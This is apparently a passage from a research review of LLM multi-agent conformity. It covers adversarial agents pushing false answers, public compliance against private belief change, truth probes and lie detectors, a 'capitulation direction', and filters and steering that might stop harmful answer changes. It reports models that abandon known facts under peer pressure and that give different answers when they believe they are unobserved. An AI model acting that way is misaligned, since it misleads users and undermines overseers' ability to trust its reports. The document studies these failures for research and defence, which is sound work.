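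Huang and colleagues tested six models on 143 questions. In each discussion, ten agents using the same model talked for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were adversaries instructed to argue for the same plausible false answer. The other agents received only a persona and a request to talk naturally, and the researchers questioned each of them privately after every round.

Without an adversary, 0.6% of ordinary agents gave the false answer in private at the end. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. So asking again alone almost never produced this particular false answer. However, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers to hard science questions when told simply to answer again, and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

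With three adversaries, ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns, but endorsed it in 19.7% of their public messages. The table breaks down their public messages by their private answer.

| Public message | Private answer false | Private answer true |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false answer | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Rejects it | 7.4% | 61.9% |
| Does neither | 58.3% | 35.8% |

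Outright compliance, where an agent endorses the false answer but still gives the true one in private, was therefore rare. The private question came after each round, so later speakers could have changed an agent's answer after its own turn. This timing does not explain the gap, because 87.7% of the false private answers were already false before the round.

Knowing the facts did not reliably keep a model from adopting a false answer. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% correctly before the discussion. After a discussion with three adversaries, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, while GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%.

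The rates also depend on the adversaries' script. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared twelve wordings of pressure with a reference script on three small models. On average, the models abandoned known facts less often under the twelve wordings than under the reference script, with a drop of 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model.

### Whether agents only report the discussion

Huang and colleagues had privately asked agents to answer using their knowledge "and what was discussed", so a false reply might only summarise the chat. They therefore returned to the saved conversations and asked a sample of the same agents what they themselves believed, adding that the agents could disagree with the discussion. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false and 9.1% became true. The share of false final answers in this sample fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Hiding which earlier messages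 were the agent's own made almost no difference, so agents were not just staying consistent with what they had said.

This is good evidence against the summary explanation, but it does not rule out cue-following. The private prompt still contained the last five rounds of chat, a total of 50 messages, including 15 from the three adversaries. Before the discussion, when the prompt contained no chat, only 0.2% of agents gave the false answer.

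Removing the chat would not give a better test of whether a model's belief has changed, because that would only repeat the initial question. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) re-asks GPT-4o-mini the original question "without persuasion context" to verify "genuine belief change". If nothing from the conversation remains in the prompt, a different answer can only reflect ordinary variation in the model's answers. Psychologists can ask a person again a week later, but a language model has no equivalent of that delay.

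A model may also have no private answer until someone asks for it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this possibility about a guessing game in which researchers interrupt a model to ask which secret it has chosen. The reply may show only what the model favours at that moment, not an earlier choice. Likewise, an agent that hedges in the chat may not be hiding a false answer, because it may not have needed to settle on an answer until it was asked privately.

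### Studies that report the reverse

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports that agents publicly agreed with policies they did not agree with privately. Twenty agents discussed policies such as a compulsory return to the office. Each agent's prompt included a private opinion, which was against the policy for sixteen agents and in favour of it for four. The opponents' prompts also said that others seemed to support the policy, and asked them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". In the discussion, between 64% and 94% of opponents conformed, depending on the model. Without these two additions to the prompt, 52% to 92% still conformed.

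However, YS asked the agents for their own opinions only before the discussion, to check that they stated the opinions they had been assigned, so the experiment does not show what they would have said in private afterwards. YS attributes the silence to opponents' mistaken belief that they were in a minority. If that were the main cause, telling them they were the majority should have ended it. But when one agent announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed, open opposition rose by more than 30 points in only 25% of scenarios with GPT-4o, 36% with Llama 3.3 70B and none with Kimi-K2.7.

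*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of compliance. Two agents with different roles discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript. At each turn, the researchers asked for one response that the partner would see and another that it would not. Both calls contained the same public history, so only the audience differed. In the baseline, the two decisions of the agent being tested differed about 3% of the time. This rose to about 40% when the prompt gave that agent a reason to avoid open disagreement, such as dependence on its partner's goodwill. Under this pressure, the rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers do not claim that the confidential response reveals what a model believes, and the decisions had no correct answer.

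*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is closer to agents privately changing their answers than the title suggests. Five agents chose between two job candidates over three rounds. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, while the agents' private notes, once pooled, favoured the stronger one. The researchers counted dissent as withheld when an agent published the majority's choice but its *previous* private answer was different. That count includes agents whose private answer moved to the majority's choice in the same round.

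The reasoning models usually changed their private answers too. Public and private answers diverged mainly in GPT-4o-mini and when agents were instructed to value agreement. A follow-up with four models replaced each agent's public answer with its private one. This increased the accuracy gain from discussion only in GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched. Some of the private changes may also have been reasonable, since the available evidence often supported the majority.

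### Why private change matters to a group

Mansuri and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a group recovers from a wrong majority. Let c be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, a the rate at which those agents then adopt the majority's answer in private, and γ the net rate at which open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones. A small correct minority grows if

(1 − c) × γ > c × a

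The left side is the gain from dissent that agents voice, and the right side is the loss from agents that go along and then change their private answer. The two are equal at a critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents withhold less than about 55% of their dissent. Lowering a to 0.1 raises the limit to 86%. In this model, compliance can trap a group in a wrong answer only if agents then adopt that answer privately.

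Huang and colleagues found a pattern that fits such a sequence among agents that spoke first in a round and still gave the true answer in private beforehand. Of those that endorsed the false answer in public, 27.8% gave it in private after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. This doesn't prove that endorsing the answer caused the change, because agents close to switching may also be more willing to concede. The mathematical model assumes that agents reconsider more often when they see more dissent, but the logs supported this in only a minority of settings.

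### What explains the different results

| Study | Where the agent's first position came from | Pressure | Discussion included in the private prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Facts learned in training | One or three adversaries among ten agents, 16 rounds | Last five rounds |
| YS | An opinion written in the prompt | An apparent majority, two rounds | None, because the question came first |
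| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | A role written in the prompt | One partner, five rounds | All public messages |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Clues in the prompt | The visible majority, three rounds | Last round's answers and all shared notes |

The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS-120B took part in three of these experiments. In Huang and colleagues' test, it adopted false answers in private more than any other model. In YS's test, 92% of its opponents conformed. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' test, its public and private decisions differed only 12–13% of the time when disagreement carried a penalty.

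Part of the contrast comes from how neutral public messages are scored. YS counts them as conformity, while Huang and colleagues count them as failures to endorse. Under YS's rule, roughly two thirds of the turns in Huang and colleagues' three-adversary condition would count as public conformity, more than the 51.6% with a false private answer. This would reverse the gap between public and private conformity.

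Huang and colleagues relate their result to research on humans, in which persistent minorities change private judgements more than public behaviour. But in an average round of their experiment, most agents that took a side supported the false answer, even though the three adversaries were a minority of the group. About 1.4 ordinary agents joined the adversaries in endorsing it, and at most 2.4 rejected it. The size of the group mattered little on average. A single ordinary agent facing a single adversary ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for ordinary agents in a group of ten with one adversary.

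A minority can change public language more than private views. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that a few persistently biased agents shifted the opinions of neutral agents, but the neutral agents adopted the minority's rhetoric more than its position.

The number of rounds also explains little. In five of Huang and colleagues' six models, at least half of the final private adoption had occurred by the end of the first round. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had the lowest rate after the first round, at 23%, but the highest at the end, so a one-round test would have made it look the most resistant.

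A more plausible explanation is that the prompts contained different information. YS's agents could read their assigned opinion in the prompt at any time, and so could the agents in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, whose prompt states "Your current private preference is: Apple." Huang and colleagues' agents had to recall the true fact from training while the prompt repeated a false one. No experiment has varied only this part of the prompt, for instance by adding the true fact to the agents' instructions.

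The best-supported explanation is that models comply when the prompt gives them a reason to. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues produced compliance by penalizing disagreement, and Mansuri and colleagues increased it by telling agents to value agreement. Both compared conditions within the same task. Huang and colleagues gave their agents no such reason, and few endorsed an answer they rejected in private.

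When Mansuri and colleagues asked for the public and private answers in one reply, the private answer stayed opposed to the majority more often than when they asked for it in a separate call. The same round could therefore count as compliance or as private adoption, depending on how they asked.

### A false private answer can coexist with a trace of the true one

Attention heads that copy an answer from the prompt can shape a private answer just as they shape a public one, since both are outputs. Override could therefore happen even when peers cannot see the answer.

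In one example from Huang and colleagues, three adversaries insisted that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, when the right answer is Amsterdam. An ordinary agent named Grace privately answered Orchies, "despite many sources incorrectly stating Amsterdam". The model evidently had access to the right answer, since it mentioned Amsterdam in the same sentence. But other agents had mentioned Amsterdam in the chat, so finding it in the activations would not show that the model had recalled it from training. Using a premise that nobody states, like the one in *Silent Dissent*, would avoid this problem.

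Token probabilities are an intermediate measure, between a model's stated answer and its activations. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) records what debating agents say, which answer they choose and the probabilities behind that choice. It treats those probabilities as responses to the context, not as direct measurements of belief. They could still show whether a wrong private answer is only slightly more probable than the true one or leaves it with almost no probability.

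No published study appears to have asked models a question in private and also searched their activations for the right answer on the same runs. Ni and Zou read activations but asked nothing in private, while Huang and colleagues asked in private but did not read activations. The ballots in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* had no correct answer to search for.

The combined experiment looks feasible. Some of Huang and colleagues' models have open weights, and the researchers could rebuild the exact prompt behind each private answer from their logs. They could then rerun those prompts and look inside the model for the true answer, or a premise of it, as it gives the false one in private. Finding it would be evidence that an override can happen without an audience. Failing to find it would support replacement, provided the same method could find the true answer in cases where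 the model was known to have it.

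## Whether a readable trace means the model still knows

Suppose researchers ran that combined experiment and decoded "Amsterdam" from inside an agent that had just privately answered "Orchies". This would support the override account only if the decoded signal were the model's own knowledge. The signal could instead be a by-product of reading the question, unused by the rest of the network, or a pattern the probe learned from the researchers' labels.

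### The case against reading beliefs from activations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They trained the first kind on labelled true and false statements, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. These probes classified scientific statements that were not in their training data with 81–83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53–60%. The probes had learned to detect something other than truth that accompanies it in simple sentences.

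The other kind of probe, which Burns and colleagues had proposed, needs no labels. It reads pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and gives each sentence a probability p. Training minimises

loss = (1 − p(sentence) − p(negation))² + min(p(sentence), p(negation))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. Most had just learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms.

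Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data would solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and those also tend to be widely believed and easy to look up. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would score just as well as a probe for truth. It would also pass any test of logical consistency, because the probabilities that a sentence has both properties and that it lacks at least one always add up to 1.

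Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts whether share prices will rise or fall by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of his opinion, and he does not use them when he buys shares. A probe trained to find correct answers could likewise extract them from a network that never uses those answers.

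They leave open whether models have beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a network trained only to predict text might likewise benefit from tracking what is true. They see this as largely an empirical question.

### Better models, better layers and remaining confounders

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the negation failure to weak models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard because 0.5 is chance level.

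A probe's performance on negated statements also depends on the layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, these probes scored an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, which means they almost always ranked true ones below false ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both affirmative and negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of LLaMA 30B, so this early-layer failure does not explain their result. The weakness of the older model is the likelier reason.

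Neither reply addresses the worry that a probe could track something else that coincides with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem. One test tells a model to give its answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the false answer follows the instruction. Another test has models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and puts true and false answers after the same character prompt.

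The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | True and false answers after the same character prompt | Truth against instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.032 |
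| Simple statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores near 0 in the last column mean that the probe mostly tracked whether the model complied with the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on data in which they separated truth from both compliance and likelihood. Its scores show that better data can remove known confounders. Unknown confounders remain, since in Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with character prompts.

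These confounders matter when a model flips to a wrong answer that its peers pushed, because that answer becomes the most likely continuation and may also look like what the prompt asks for. A probe that tracks likelihood or compliance would then score the answer as true, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the wrong answer had replaced what the model knew.

### Four claims that need different tests

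Statements that a model "still knows" the answer tend to run together four claims.

| Claim | Test that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | Any decoder, however complex, recovers it on new questions |
| A simple probe can read it | A linear probe succeeds on new questions, beats shuffled labels and an untrained network, and passes tests that separate truth from its usual companions |
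| The model uses it | Changing that signal alone changes the answer in the predicted way, while changing an unrelated signal does not |
| The model believes it | The signal is also consistent across wordings and subjects, guides other answers, and matches the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers |

The claim that an answer is present in a network is very weak. The text "4 × 28 + 15" already determines 127, so a powerful enough decoder could compute the answer even if the network never did.

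A linear probe is less able than a more complex one to compute the answer itself. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, their probes scored 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so training had created the structure the probes detected. A probe's failure to find information also needs a control, like the one that cast doubt on Ni and Zou's search for the original answer letter.

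Even when a probe is right and the output is wrong, the model may not have a confident hidden answer. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old models. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was unsure. They often contradicted each other with confidence on only one of three datasets, and the probe also made many errors there. Override in the strong sense requires more than a slight preference for the right answer, but flip studies rarely report how confident the probe is in that answer.

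Showing that a model uses a signal requires changing the signal already there, but Ni and Zou's injection test added a stronger one. Patching a whole vector shows even less about a particular signal, because it also replaces everything else in the vector.

An intervention can also fail to isolate what it is meant to change. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents factual agreement and agreement with whatever the user says in largely separate ways. Yet steering the model away from agreement reduced both, cutting agreement by 89% on topics where it had agreed with either side and by 14% on correct facts, such as the earth being round. The drop on correct facts would not have shown up if the test had used only false claims.

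*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for belief, which a signal can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* also cites the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of error. A belief probe should therefore mark a falsehood as true when the model believes it. Most truth probes are never tested for this. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant, but they discarded every question on which that answer was wrong, so their probe could be tracking either belief or truth.

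### A false direction in two small models

Probing can go wrong even when the target is much simpler than belief. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a sign that a model is about to give in. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, and a user then objected in one of four ways, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen flipped 42% of its correct answers and Llama flipped 43%.

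The researchers recorded the residual stream just before the second reply. For each question, they subtracted the average activation before a kept answer from the average before a flip, then averaged these differences across questions to get a candidate "capitulation direction". Such a direction would not contain the right answer, so finding one would not by itself favour either override or replacement.

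In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, the direction separated flips from kept answers in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.81. In Llama, with the full data, the AUROC was 0.71. But the researchers scored the direction on the same replies they used to compute it. Each activation in Qwen has 1,536 dimensions, and with so few examples, a direction can separate the examples it was computed from under almost any labelling.

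Three checks exposed the problem:

- They computed the direction without one question, scored that question, and repeated this for every question. The pilot's AUROC fell to 0.53. With the full data, the best scores were 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama.
- They shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the whole procedure. To stand out from meaningless labels, a direction had to score above 0.574 in Qwen and 0.581 in Llama. Qwen's barely did, and Llama's did not.
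- They used the same procedure to separate prompts with an objection from prompts without one. It scored 1.000 in both models, so the method could find a direction that was known to exist.

The positive control is easy because the objection is visible in the prompt. It shows that the procedure works, but not that it would detect a subtle signal. Still, neither model came near 0.70, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction.

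### A usable direction in larger models

Two months later, the same researchers repeated the search in eight models, using 568 questions and five wordings of each kind of objection. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports a direction above 0.70 only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The researchers then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer in three models and counted flips on questions they had not used to find it.

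| Model | AUROC on held-out questions | Shuffled-label threshold | Change in flip rate after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | – |
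| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Both models from the earlier study now passed the shuffled-label threshold, so they probably do carry a weak signal.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. The model kept more of its answers and did not just withdraw them more often. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, though about three quarters of the flips remained.

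Aamir and Bin Adil argue that a direction's accuracy, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses it. The warning is sound, but three removals are weak evidence for the pattern. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is stronger because its interval rules out a drop of that size. The negative control was run in a different model, so it does not show what removing an arbitrary direction from Qwen2.5-7B would do.

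The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objection. Each question appeared with each kind of objection only once, so every comparison between a flipped answer and a kept one also compared two kinds of objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of attention heads in the first layer passed their own shuffled-label threshold, even though that layer has barely begun to process the prompt. However, directions computed separately for each kind of objection pointed partly the same way, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation.

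### How scoring can hide or create flips

The labels "flip" and "kept" can be wrong. Many studies check whether the correct answer appears in the reply, but this would count "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as keeping the answer Mars. When Aamir and Bin Adil had another language model judge which answer each reply finally committed to, measured capitulation rose by about 18 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 in Llama-3.2-1B. The judge also makes mistakes, and in the later study its labels matched a human's on 81% of replies.

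A model can also abandon its answer without choosing another. In the first study, Llama did this in 8.2% of cases and Qwen in 1.4%. In the later study, Qwen2.5-1.5B flipped more often after simple doubt than after an emotional appeal. Counting abandoned answers as flips reversed that order, but the reversed difference was not statistically significant.

Between 50% and 99% of apparent abandonments, depending on the model, were actually replies to the framing instead of the question. For example, when a user said that friends disagreed, some models replied that they had no friends. Most peer tests avoid such replies by requiring the model to answer with a letter. But the model then can't withdraw its answer, so some of the flips in these tests may really be abandonments.

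Three technical choices mattered as well:

- Running a model with less precise arithmetic changed about one label in ten.
- The software for removing directions made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13% of replies, with or without the removal, which limits how far its null result applies to normal use.
- A significance threshold that worked for a few dozen layers rejected apparently real signals in a search over hundreds of attention heads.

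### Truth probes over a conversation

A probe that passes every check on single questions may still fail later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a few examples, was enough to reverse the probe's readings. The paper therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data and tested the improved probe on longer conversations.

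In one prewritten conversation, the model's lines praise the spiritual power of chakras and end with the model calling itself a god. The probe still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions, but it reversed on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, so the probe and the output changed together. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories changed the readings much less.

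The researchers think the model adapts to a role without changing its underlying knowledge. But they read the activations after supplying an answer, so they could not easily test whether the signal in them influences what the model says. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so stable probes in small models are weak evidence that probes will be stable in larger ones.

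Checking that a frozen probe still works on undisputed facts is therefore a weaker control for peer tests, because the probe in Gemma would have passed that check while reversing on the disputed topic. A conversation's length and layout also affect how well a probe works. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth probes generalized well to short conversations ending in a lie, but very poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

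Role-play does not always change a probe's readings this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. The prompts reliably changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth readings, although false claims the figure would have believed scored higher relative to false ones he would have rejected. The smaller effect may be because a persona prompt is a weaker intervention than a conversation in which the model has already argued for a position, but the two studies also used different models and probes.

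### Testing belief through behaviour

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether models defended a false claim when challenged and whether they reasoned from it. They compared two ways of training Llama to play a character. Training on sample answers in character raised the reading for false claims by 0.05, and more intensive character training raised it by 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The difference in behaviour was much larger. After training on sample answers, Llama defended the claims 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. After the more intensive training, those figures were 62% and 70%.

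Studies of flips cannot test whether a model believes an answer by checking whether it defends that answer when others disagree. Under that test, any model that flips did not believe its original answer, so override is impossible by definition.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) conclude in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They tested four detectors, including two activation probes, on models trained to lie whose beliefs they had verified separately. The probes did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

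A more useful test for flips is to have the model reason from the claim. Suppose a model gives in to its peers and says that the capital of the Sagrada Familia's country is Rome. Researchers could then ask which currency that country used before the euro. "The peseta" would show that the model can still use the fact that the country is Spain, while "the lira" would suggest that the peers' answer had affected its other reasoning.

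## Whether internal signals can stop harmful changes of answer

A developer can use a model's internal signals without knowing whether the model believes its first answer. A system could let the model see its peers' answers, then restore the first answer whenever an internal signal suggests that the change was a mistake. To be useful, this filter must block harmful changes and let beneficial ones through. Hu argues that this is exactly as hard as telling whether the model's first answer was right.

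### Why a filter is a test of self-knowledge

Take only the questions on which a model changed its answer. By definition, a change is harmful if the first answer was right and not otherwise. A score that ranks harmful changes above the rest therefore ranks right first answers above wrong ones equally well. Hu's proposition, in simplified form, is

best AUROC for detecting harmful changes = best AUROC for detecting right first answers

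where both sides cover only changed answers and use the same signals. In the ice-cube case, a filter could restore Qwen2.5-7B's first answer for good reason only if some signal indicated that heat does move from the hand to the ice cube.

The proposition is true by definition, so it doesn't show that filters work badly. A model with perfect self-knowledge would allow a perfect filter. The evidence for a practical limit comes from measurements of the model's own signals, such as its stated confidence, token probabilities and activations. Outside evidence, such as a calculator's result, can give a system more information about whether the first answer was right, and these measurements don't limit how much.

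Hu also counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, but some of these changes lead to another wrong answer, so blocking them loses no correct answers. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, about half of the changes from wrong answers led to another wrong answer. Where such changes are common, a filter's score overstates the damage it does.

Hu measured both sides on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives AUROCs, and those for self-knowledge cover all questions, not just those where the answer changed.

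| Model | ARC: self-knowledge | ARC: harmful against beneficial changes | TruthfulQA: self-knowledge | TruthfulQA: harmful against beneficial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Two more model families also scored between 0.64 and 0.89. The filter seems to beat self-knowledge only for Gemma-2-9B on ARC, but that result is based on only 35 changed answers, compared with 53 to 143 in the other cases. Increasing model size beyond 7 billion parameters helped little, since Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

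Among the more elaborate signals, a probe on a single layer scored about 0.61, and a probe that read how the peers' answers had changed the late layers scored 0.81 to 0.83. These are only the best scores Hu could find, and the gain from 0.61 suggests that better probes might score higher. Hu nevertheless treats 0.81 to 0.83 as the same ceiling, because it matches the better self-knowledge scores. Combining three output signals did not help. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than chance.

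### What an AUROC of 0.80 would buy

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a model makes 100 changes, 60 harmful and 40 beneficial, and a filter separates them with an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose also that the scores of each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, as Hu assumes in a simulation. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

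√2 × Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 1.19

where Φ⁻¹(0.80), about 0.84, is the point below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies. To block 95% of the harmful changes, the cutoff must lie 1.64 standard deviations below their average. That is also 0.45 below the average of the beneficial changes, so the filter blocks about 68% of those too.

| Rule | Harmful changes blocked (of 60) | Beneficial changes blocked (of 40) | Net effect on right answers |
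|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every change | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Block every change | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Filter set to block 95% of harmful changes | 57 | 27 | +10 |
| Filter set for the best net effect | 50 | 16 | +14 |
| Perfect filter | 60 | 0 | +40 |

When 60 of 100 changes are harmful and 40 are beneficial, the filter is far from perfect but still useful, though much of its benefit comes from stopping a model that changes its answer too often. If 40 were harmful and 60 beneficial, allowing every change would gain 20 right answers, while the filter, which blocks 95% of harmful changes, would gain only about 18. With the original 60 harmful and 40 beneficial changes, a filter that blocks 57 of the harmful ones would also block 35 of the beneficial ones at an AUROC of 0.64, the low end of Hu's measured range, or 19 at 0.89, the high end.

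### Steering towards the first answer

Steering might do better than a filter because it alters the computation instead of evaluating the result. Hu concedes that the proposition doesn't settle whether it does, because steering also affects which answers change. Hu therefore counted both kinds of change on ARC while steering models along the direction that separates right from wrong answers.

Hu concludes that the two kinds of change rise and fall together. In Llama-3.1-8B, their rates stayed within one percentage point of each other over the main range of steering strengths. But neither rate moved by more than 1.3 points in that range, so this is weak evidence about what an effective intervention would do. Steering had much more effect in Qwen2.5-3B, which changed almost every answer when it was not steered.

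| Steering strength, Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful changes (points) | Beneficial changes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| +1 | −7.4 | −4.7 |
| +2 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| +4 | −63.1 | −30.3 |

At the highest strength, steering Qwen2.5-3B prevented about 65% of harmful changes and 31% of beneficial ones. Hu concludes that this isn't a usable safeguard because it also prevents so many corrections, and Llama showed no similar effect. A filter with an AUROC of about 0.73 would prevent the same percentages under the normal distributions of the worked example. The Qwen result therefore fits the claim that steering can't outperform self-knowledge, but not the stronger claim that steering has no selective effect.

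### Groups that start out wrong

Hu next let groups of agents revise their answers over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, groups that began mostly right ended with the right answer 71–100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0–32% for groups that began mostly wrong.

A simple model explains where the outcome tips. Let p be the share of agents that are right, μ the share of wrong agents that chose the most popular wrong answer, and r the confidence of wrong agents relative to right ones. If agents adopt the answer with the most confidence behind it, the right answer wins when

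p > μ × r × (1 − p)

The two sides are equal at p* = μr / (1 + μr). With Hu's measured averages of μ = 0.61 and r = 0.95, the tipping point is about 37%, close to where outcomes changed in the experiment. A group can recover with fewer than half its members right because the wrong members are split between different answers. Hu regards the model as illustrative because hiding the agents' confidence did not change the results.

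Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 did not help. Groups of different models scored 60–66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71–77% of their best member, though a developer may not know in advance which member is best. Reading votes from the models' activations may not help either, since Ni and Zou found that these latent votes were no more accurate than stated votes after one round of discussion.

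In a simulation, Hu gave every agent a filter and looked at groups in which at least four in five agents were initially wrong. Without a filter, all of these groups settled on a wrong answer. A filter with an AUROC of 0.64 left 98% of them wrong, and one with 0.89 left 41% wrong. Reducing this to 5% required an AUROC of at least 0.96. Hu says filters in the measured range leave the problem largely intact, but at the top of that range the filter prevents more than half of the failures.

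*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) estimated how much accuracy would improve if agents never abandoned a correct answer. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated for five rounds, and an oracle with access to the correct answers locked in each agent's answer as soon as it was right. Accuracy rose from 50% to 68% on formal logic, and from 71% to 83% on average over seven tasks. These gains overstate how much a filter would help, because the oracle also preserves lucky guesses that agents make during the debate.

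Their practical substitute let an agent keep its answer if that answer matched the previous round's majority. This raised the average to 75%, below the 77% from a plain vote with no debate. Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why debate adds so little. If an agent's peers, on average, favour the right answer exactly as much as it does, counting their answers as evidence leaves its expected belief in that answer unchanged. Some agents move towards the right answer and others away from it, and these shifts cancel out on average.

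### Instructions and training against giving in

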